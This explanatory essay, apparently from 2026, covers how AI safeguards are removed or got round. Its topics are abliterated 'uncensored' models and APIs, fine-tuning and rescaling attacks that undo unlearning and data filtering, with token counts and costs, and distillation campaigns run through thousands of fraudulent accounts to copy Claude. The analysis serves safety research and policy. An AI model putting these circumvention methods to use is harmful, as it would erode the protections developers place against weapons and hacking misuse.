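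Some modified models are openly meant for attackers. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October it removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive cyber operations. It left up other models by the same maker, including another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards that, according to the maker, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one and not the others. The rule is hard to apply because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime.

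Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing the results to everyone is a different matter. He called such a collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". If he is right, a platform can still reduce harm by refusing to host these models, because people who lack the skill or patience to make their own would lose access, although this would not restore the limit for capable attackers.

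How people use the models is much harder to find out. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that the models run on users' own computers and don't need the internet, so the original developers can't see the questions. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal. Several people wrote on X that they had used modified models to generate pornography. The Counter Extremism Project, which monitors extremist groups, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. This shows an intention to misuse a model, but not that the answers were correct or that the person could have acted on them.

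A user doesn't need a computer that can run the model. In 2026 a company called Abliteration.ai was selling access to modified open-weight models over the internet. According to its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company places no restrictions on content, charges by the amount of text and keeps no record of what customers ask or receive. Anthropic's customers also send requests to a model on someone else's machine, but Anthropic uses that arrangement to filter requests and keep records.

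The company defends this as help for people who protect computer systems. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the co-founder, who goes by Devon, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. A security team testing its own network needs to try what a criminal would try, and a model that refuses to write attack code is little help. Some cybersecurity firms find unrestricted models valuable for such exercises, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared the modified models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer that lets customers set up their own guardrails. It was also working on measures against violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

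The lack of identity checks weakens the argument that Abliteration.ai is a service for defenders. Anthropic accepts that defenders need a model with fewer restrictions, which is part of the reason for Mythos 5.1, but it tries to establish who they are first. Abliteration.ai has no comparable way to tell a defender from an attacker. In its favor, vetting takes time and may exclude small firms and independent researchers, and Anthropic admits that its filters block some harmless work. These problems are a reason to make vetting quicker and broader, but they don't explain why a service for defenders should be open to everyone else.

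The people who make and study these models disagree about the balance of benefits and risks too. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an obvious interest in this being true, and it would be hard to check because the models run privately. Woodward agrees that unrestricted models can help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risk, since nobody can control a model after its release. Arditi, whose research helped make removal possible, is torn. He would like a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

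The danger of an unrestricted copy still depends on what the original model could do. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, according to Stokel-Walker. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were gone. A model that never refuses can still give a wrong answer or write code that fails. These cases are strong evidence that someone with a copy can easily unlock an ability the model already has, but no evidence about how hard it is to add one it never had, for instance because the developer left the subject out of the training data.

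## Limits that leave the ability out of the model

Removing a model's refusals doesn't enable it to answer questions about a subject it never learned. Anyone with a copy who wants answers has to teach the model first, which takes suitable text, compute and some skill. Developers can leave a subject out by filtering the training data, suppressing the subject during training, or making the model unlearn it afterwards. In each case the limit is in the weights, so every copy has it. The proliferation argument then depends on how easily someone with a copy can put the ability back.

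### How an ability comes to be missing

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of text. In each training step, a program computes a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

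Data filtering removes unwanted text before training begins. The developer has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions, usually with a list of keywords or a classifier (a small model that sorts documents into categories). The main model never trains on the removed documents, but it may learn part of the subject from related ones that remain.

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects text on the forbidden subject and on other subjects, then trains the model to do badly on the forbidden subject and as well as before on everything else. A common method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it processes forbidden text, and keeps them the same as before for other text. The model had the ability before unlearning, and it may still have most of it even if its answers don't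 show it.

A developer can suppress a subject during training, while the model is still learning everything else. One way is to alternate ordinary training steps with steps that make the model worse at the subject. Another is to confine what the model learns about the subject to a small part of the network, then delete that part at the end.

### Tamper resistance as a ratio

Suppose *T* is the number of tokens of fine-tuning that a model needs to reach a chosen score on the missing subject. Researchers can then express tamper resistance as a ratio:

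*R* = *T*<sub>limited model</sub> / *T*<sub>baseline</sub>

If the limited model needs 60 million tokens and the baseline needs 3 million, *R* is 20. The chosen score is usually that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. That model needs no fine-tuning to reach its own score, so the baseline is often another limited model. A method that is "twenty times more resistant" than filtering may therefore be far more than twenty times as resistant as unlearning, or barely resistant if filtering is easy to undo.

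The ratio also depends on the attack. A holder will look for the attack that restores the ability with the fewest tokens, so *T* should be the number of tokens that attack uses. Researchers can only estimate *T* by trying several attacks, so every figure for it is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

### Unlearning after training

Abilities removed by unlearning are usually easy to restore. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

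Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Unlearning methods train a model to give bad answers now but don't constrain how it responds to later training. A model can score very low on a subject, yet training on a few new documents can still raise its score quickly. They tested this with a model of 2 billion weights that had never seen facts about 20 invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods using some of the facts, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about the same authors. They scored how much of the text the model could reproduce on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 after another method.

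Li and colleagues proposed pushing selected units of the network into a range where they hardly respond to training. The gains over existing methods were modest. On questions about hazardous biology, a model of 7 billion weights protected this way scored 34.1% after 125 steps of attack, compared with 65.4% for the unprotected model and 34.8% for the best existing method. On the authors test, the method failed completely for the largest model, which had 9 billion weights. When the attacker used different facts from the developer, the protected model reproduced slightly more of the text than the unprotected one (a score of 92.9 against 90.9 out of 100). Its score fell to 45.1, a much better result, when both used the same facts, but a developer can't know in advance which documents an attacker will choose.

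Researchers had earlier tried to train models against attackers directly. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. They applied it to both knowledge about weapons and refusals, and described it as the first method to prove robust under the tests they considered. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, reports that two later evaluations by other researchers found that the method held up poorly against fine-tuning attacks and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use it as a comparison, partly because of these results and partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

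*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make unlearning last longer. The researchers first trained a model that already had the unwanted ability to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information. Even in this ideal case, a few steps of fine-tuning brought the ability back. But when they trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one, it picked up the wanted abilities and not the unwanted ones. This is distillation, which rivals use to copy a model, but here a developer uses it on its own model. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't inherit what is hidden in the old weights.

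Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried a version that takes less. They added random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, which partly erased its weights, and then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged copy. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the experiments covered models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps, so they don't show how the method would do on a large model or against a longer attack.

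### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much larger test of filtering. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on all the data and others on data without text related to biological threats. Another AI model drew up a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific papers and similar documents. Over 90% of the documents in the training data contained fewer than two of the keywords and were kept. The rest were flagged. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a classifier examined the flagged documents in the last stage of training and returned the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training.

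The researchers tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

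O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps. Most earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. The filtered models resisted this attack better than models protected by circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking also stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a company might do without meaning to remove a safeguard. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after that fine-tuning.

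The filtered models could still use the missing information if somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

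O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model would add little. This seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires a novice to understand and combine dozens of papers, where the model's explanations may be most of the help. A model that can search the web would also find many of the passages itself. When a developer controls access to the model, its ability to use passages it is given is useful, because the developer could give only trusted users a database of the missing material.

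The researchers also tried to add to the protection from filtering by teaching the model false biology. This added no convincing protection and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspected that the false documents taught the model enough about the style of the subject to guess well.

The main practical difficulty is deciding what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on suppression, notes that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer can lose less harmless biology by setting a higher bar for removal, but that leaves more of the hazardous text in. Harmful passages can also appear in documents that are mostly about something else.

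### Suppression during training

Shilov and colleagues tried to make the limit depend less on perfect labels. Before training, they reserved a small part of the network for the subject they wanted to remove. Documents labelled as belonging to that subject could change only the reserved weights. On some of the other documents, they switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. Documents with uncertain labels could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which deleted whatever those weights had learned.

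The method tolerates mislabelled documents because once the reserved part encodes most of what the model knows about biology, an unlabelled biology article produces its largest changes there too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network, whereas with filtering all of it would have. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

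They then trained a model of 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. To bring the model's loss on biology back to that of an unfiltered model, an attacker had to train it on about 92 million tokens of biology text. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million, about a seventh as many. But a model trained with strict filtering, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and the environment, needed 92 million too, and one trained without only biology needed 85 million. The new method was therefore hardly more resistant than filtering. It did keep more of the neighbouring subjects for the same amount of biology removed, but it took about 5 or 6% more compute.

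One training run of this kind produces two models, one with the reserved part and one without. Shilov and colleagues suggest giving the complete version to trusted users, such as researchers working on defences against disease, and the reduced version to everyone else. The two versions would have different weights, unlike Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A thief who copied the reduced version would have to restore the missing subject, and the developer could concentrate its security on the complete one.

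*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of a large collection of educational web text and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. This technique tends to damage general abilities when used on a finished model. Here the ordinary steps kept repairing the damage to other subjects, so the model got much worse at medicine and only slightly worse at other subjects, though biology declined more than the others.

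To measure tamper resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model's loss. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions. "Token filtering" removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, and the RMU column shows filtered models with unlearning added.

| Weights in the model | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression | Suppression compared with filtering |
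|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Suppression became more effective as the models grew, while filtering alone did not. The twenty-fold figure is the most encouraging result so far for limits built into weights, but an attacker still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in training, to restore the ability in the largest model. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model also lost its lead over token filtering by the end of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so some of the increase with size could be due to chance.

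The figures for filtering differ widely between these studies. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models recovered after about 0.1 million tokens and Shilov and colleagues' after 85 to 92 million, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. The studies also used different subjects, tests and attacks. A single fine-tuning step in Shilov and colleagues' attack used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than twice what Glarou and Jaggi's attacker needed in total. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate (the size of each step) and schedule that restored each model fastest. The token counts therefore depend as much on the attack as on the model, which makes comparisons across papers unreliable.

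### Missing information and slow recovery

The case for filtering assumes that a model without the information must take a long time to acquire it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this doesn't follow. The information in a model is what its weights or outputs reveal now, while the speed of recovery depends on how its outputs change when somebody trains it. Two models with identical outputs can respond very differently to the same training.

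For example, a model might have two weights, *a* and *b*, and multiply its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by both, so that its output is *abx*. The forbidden ability is to output *x*, which requires *ab* = 1. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, its output is always 0, whatever *b* is, so nobody can learn anything about *x* from the output.

Now a holder fine-tunes the model, with the loss ½(*ab* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. At *a* = 0 the gradient is −*b* for the first weight and 0 for the second. A step of size *η* therefore changes *a* from 0 to *ηb* and leaves *b* alone, and the product becomes *ηb*<sup>2</sup>. With a step size of 0.1, the result after one step is:

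| Value of *b* at release | Output at release | Product *ab* after one step (goal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0, and it never changes |

All four models lack the ability equally at release, but after one training step the first has almost recovered it and the third has barely begun to. The third is still easy to retrain. A holder can recover the ability at once by choosing a step size of 100, or can get the fast model by changing *b* to 3 before training, which leaves every output the same. Even the last model resists only training by gradients, since the holder could change its parameters by hand.

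Large networks contain many weights that affect the output only through such products, so anyone with the file can scale one up and the other down without changing any answer. Rosati and colleagues call this changing the model's parameterization. Any guarantee of slow recovery has to hold even for the version that recovers fastest among those someone can make this way. They prove that knowing how much information a model contains isn't enough to guarantee slow recovery, because in examples like this a model with no information about the subject recovers in a single step. A guarantee would also have to limit how much progress an attack can make at each step.

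They then applied the idea to the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio for 293 steps, and kept 100 other questions to test whether the models had learned more than the answers they had seen. They repeated each run three times with the questions in a different order.

| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
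|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model, from which no information had been removed, slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artefact of the parameterization, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for this.

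The mathematical result is convincing, and it shows that a clean dataset is not proof of safety. The experiment supports the broader conclusion less well. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model, but the paper reports no run in which the unfiltered model was rescaled to learn quickly. If rescaling speeds up that model too, the filtered one may still be behind. On the new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap between the two ordinary models. With 100 questions and three runs, these scores are rather uncertain.

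The slowed unfiltered model reproduces only part of what filtering does. Rescaling slows the model's improvement under attack but doesn't change its answers, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained it until it could answer half of WMDP-Bio. Anyone who asks can still get that information from it, while the filtered model lacks most of it at release. The attack was also short and used exam questions rather than the 305 million tokens of scientific text in the original test, so it doesn't show how quickly a rescaled model would recover in that test. In the body of the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their claim to these runs. They also accept that filtering and unlearning can be useful without certifying anything.

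Their result for unlearning is starker. They removed two categories of news from a very small language model, which then took 280 training steps to recover them, or 25 after rescaling. This was a single pair of runs, but it suggests that some apparent unlearning is little more than an unfavourable choice of scale.

Glarou and Jaggi's test partly answers the objection, because their attacker picked the fastest learning rate for each model, which would have exposed the model with *b* = 0.1 in the example. But a learning rate changes the size of all the steps together, whereas rescaling can speed up some weights relative to others. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that they did not try every way of modifying the weights. Until someone repeats their attack on rescaled models, the twenty-fold figure applies only to attackers who fine-tune the file without modifying it first.

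### What a twenty-fold increase costs

Token counts are easier to judge when converted to money. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a model with 6.9 billion weights used 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. That is 34 chip-hours, or roughly 9 million tokens per chip-hour. The conversion requires three assumptions: compute per token is proportional to the number of weights, chips work equally efficiently on models of any size, and renting a chip costs $3 an hour. Readers who prefer a different rental price can scale the last column.

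| Fine-tuning run | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, filtering only | 0.10 million | 0.002 | half a cent |
| 1 billion weights, filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | 0.035 | 10 cents |
| 6.9 billion weights, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 34 | $100 |
| The same model, 20 times as many tokens | 6.1 billion | 680 | $2,000 |
| 690 billion weights, the attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | 3,400 | $10,000 |
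| The same model, 20 times as many tokens | 6.1 billion | 68,000 | $200,000 |

For the largest model in *DETER*, the twenty-fold increase raises the time needed to undo the limit from six seconds to two minutes on one chip, which would stop nobody. If the same ratio applied to a limit that took $100 to undo, a hobbyist would have to spend $2,000 and wait four weeks with a single rented chip. That would put off many people who only wanted to experiment. An intelligence service could easily afford even the $200,000 for the very large model.

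Finding enough text may be a bigger obstacle than getting enough chips. O'Brien and colleagues trained twice on a collection of about 150 million tokens. An attacker who needed 6.1 billion would have to repeat that collection about 40 times, probably with less benefit each time, or find far more text on a narrow subject. The hobbyist also has to know which documents matter and recognise whether the model's new answers are correct. A state that employs biologists would find both much easier, though it also needs the model less.

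Even after a twenty-fold increase, removing the limit takes little training compared with building the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their model on 550 billion tokens, so 6.1 billion tokens of fine-tuning is about 1% of the original training. For removal to take as much training as a new model, the limit would have to withstand 90 times that much fine-tuning. Anyone who restores the ability can also publish the resulting model, as people do with models whose refusals they have removed.

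### Large models and general skills

Developers would most want these limits in models much larger than those tested. The main models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion weights and those in *DETER* have at most about 1 billion, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. The evidence on how the limits hold up as models get larger is mixed. Suppression held up better in Glarou and Jaggi's larger models, and leakage was lower in Shilov and colleagues' larger models, but Li and colleagues' method failed on the largest model they tested.

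It may also be harder to keep knowledge out of larger models. They tend to learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip through a filter may add more to what they know. Bengio and colleagues report that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can plant an unwanted behaviour in a model, regardless of its size. Shilov and colleagues conclude from this that filters have to become more accurate as models and datasets grow, because the same number of missed documents makes up a smaller share of the data. The parallel is loose, since planting a behaviour differs from teaching a science. A more capable model is also likely to infer more from the related subjects it did learn, which was Bostrom's worry about withholding information.

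How well filtering works also depends on the subject. All of these experiments removed something fairly separate from the rest of the data, such as biology, medicine, a language or a set of invented authors. Bengio and colleagues mention evidence that filtering works better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Developing a weapon requires many specific facts, and a model that lacks a few of them may fail, but any model that has learned ordinary language can write an insult.

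Programming is a harder case because a model that writes good software has to understand how software fails, which is most of what it needs to find and exploit a weakness. A developer could remove working attack code and descriptions of known attacks from the training data, but the general skill would remain, and the model could practise on any program it could run. Removing all programming data would take away one of the main reasons people pay for these models. This may be why Anthropic restricts hacking with filters instead.

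General intelligence is even harder to leave out, because a model picks up the ability to reason, plan and learn from almost all of its training data. A "forget" set for general intelligence would therefore also cover most of what makes the model useful.

General ability also makes missing facts easy to restore. In Rosati and colleagues' experiment with news categories, a model that had learned ordinary English but had no training in the categories reached the target in about 75 steps, while a model with random weights had not reached it after 1,000. A capable model with a gap in its knowledge is like the model that knew English, so its holder only has to supply the facts. A model that lacks general ability because it is small, or because its developer trained it on little data, is closer to the random one. Making it capable would take its holder about as much work as training a new model,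 but the limited model would also be far less useful to its developer.

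## Rebuilding the system without its files

A limit in the weights affects only people who use those weights. A rival laboratory that never gets the file can train its own model on the original model's answers, repeat a published or leaked method, or wait until training costs less. The result is a different model, with whatever limits the laboratory chooses.

### Training a model on another model's answers

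In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. To distil a closed model, a rival sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to predict them token by token. The student has usually been pre-trained already, so it knows the language and many facts. It mostly learns from the teacher how to approach a task, such as how to divide a programming job into steps or recover from an error.

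Rivals collect a model's reasoning and grades as well as its finished answers. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can imitate each step as well as the result. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many answers and training makes the highly graded ones more likely. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

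The student doesn't inherit the teacher's filters, and its developer can leave refusals out of the training data. In February 2026 Anthropic said distilled models were unlikely to retain its safeguards, and by September it said the safeguards do not transfer. The student's developer can still add restrictions, which may be very different from the teacher's. Anthropic found DeepSeek asking Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects.

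Filters do keep the answers they block out of the student's training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable's filter spoiled the results, and Zhipu's employees eventually gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The filter protected Fable's skills, but a rival needs only one capable model with a weak filter to learn from. Limits on a capability are therefore less likely to hold as more companies sell access to similar models, much as they are when more people hold the weights.

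A filter on one subject may also protect less than it seems to. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a leading model can help a student model develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if the collected exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic gives no figures and has an interest in making distillation look dangerous, but the claim is plausible because a student may already have the facts from pre-training and lack only the reasoning to use them.

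This also weakens data filtering as a defence against distillation. A teacher that never learned virology can't pass it on, and Lee and colleagues relied on this property when they used distillation to make unlearning last. But the rival may have left virology papers in the student's training data. The student would then combine the teacher's general skill with knowledge of virology, without anyone having to remove a limit.

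Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, give a rough idea of the result. The Decoder reports that British and American government institutes found it better at offensive cyber tasks than China's GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. It helped with attacks despite its safeguards. According to the article's headline, distillation may explain the gap. If Kimi K3 was trained on other models' answers, those models' filters could have blocked the answers about hacking. A smaller training budget or less practice on such tasks could also explain the gap.

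### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

American companies and officials have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation since DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, traces the accusations to David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, in that month. OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and had found new ways around OpenAI's defences.

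Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made the same accusation about R1 in written testimony to the committee. He pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper describes using external data to improve the model. This is weak evidence by itself, since external data can come from many places.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it accused three laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during one of these campaigns, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).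 By September Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
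| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count | |

SenseTime is in the September report because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The five September counts total about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic doesn't give the lengths of the exchanges, but if they average 1,000 tokens, Alibaba alone collected about 150 billion tokens, compared with the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their filtered models from scratch.

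Other accusers give less detail. Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

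The latest accusations concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* summarises a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train their newest models. None of the three companies had confirmed this, and nobody has published technical evidence. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. The sources said the Chinese laboratories turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. Anthropic believes its new measures cut the amount of data taken by 90% to 99%. If both claims are true, a company can make its own model much harder to distil, but rivals can still distil another company's model, as in Zhipu's case.

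Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that the allegations came from anxiety about losing technological dominance and that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

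The accusers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also have interests at stake, since both sell competing models and Anthropic campaigns for export controls on chips. Their counts of accounts and exchanges are probably the most reliable part of the evidence, because a company can see the traffic on its own servers. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts. Measuring how much the answers improved the rivals' models is even harder, because it would require training the same model with and without those answers. But the proliferation argument depends only on some laboratories being willing and able to copy this way, and the evidence for that is fairly strong.

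A laboratory that distills another's model still needs resources of its own. Anthropic argues that extracting answers on this scale takes advanced chips, so chip supply still matters. The laboratory must also be able to query the teacher model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public.

### Knowing that, knowing how and having the means

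A laboratory can also rebuild a system without querying the original if it knows that such a system is possible, knows how to build it, and has the resources to do so. Keeping the original's weights secret does not directly prevent a laboratory from meeting any of these conditions.

A public demonstration of a system shows others that it can be built. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, with a paper on how to train such a model. Even if DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's outputs, o1 had shown that the approach was worth pursuing.

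Restricting access to a model doesn't hide what it can do if the developer publishes its test results. Only vetted customers can use the full hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5.1, but every competitor can read how often it turned browser crashes into working attacks. Leaving an ability out of a model reveals less, because the model can't demonstrate what it never learned. Rivals would still have a good reason to try to rebuild the model for its other abilities.

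Laboratories can get help from the models they are trying to match, as well as from papers and new staff. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and advance its research on model architecture, and SenseTime used it to write the program for its distillation project. Most of this looks like ordinary programming, so a filter for dangerous subjects would be unlikely to block it.

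Someone who repeats a method to train a new model can skip the data filter or the step that suppresses a capability, which saves a little compute. They also avoid the work of removing the limit, which someone who starts with a limited model would have to do.

Knowing how to build something is different from having the means to build it. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who worked out for the *Progressive* how a hydrogen bomb operates, had no way to build one. Most people who understand how to train a language model similarly lack the chips, data and colleagues to build a leading system. This lack of means protects any system from being rebuilt, whether or not its capabilities are limited, but the protection weakens as the cost of building one falls.

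### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Suppose a developer spends *C*<sub>0</sub> to train the first model that reaches some level of capability. If the cost of reaching that same level falls by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If the first model cost $100 million, the training would cost 100 / 3<sup>2</sup>, or about $11 million, after two years with *g* = 3, and 100 / 6<sup>2</sup>, or about $2.8 million, with *g* = 6. A group with a budget *B* could afford the training after ln(*C*<sub>0</sub> / *B*) / ln *g* years. The last column of the table shows this time for a budget of $1 million.

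| Yearly factor *g* | Cost after 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $69 million | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 |
| 6 | $55 million | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 |
| 16 | $40 million | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 1.7 |
| 60 | $26 million | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.1 |

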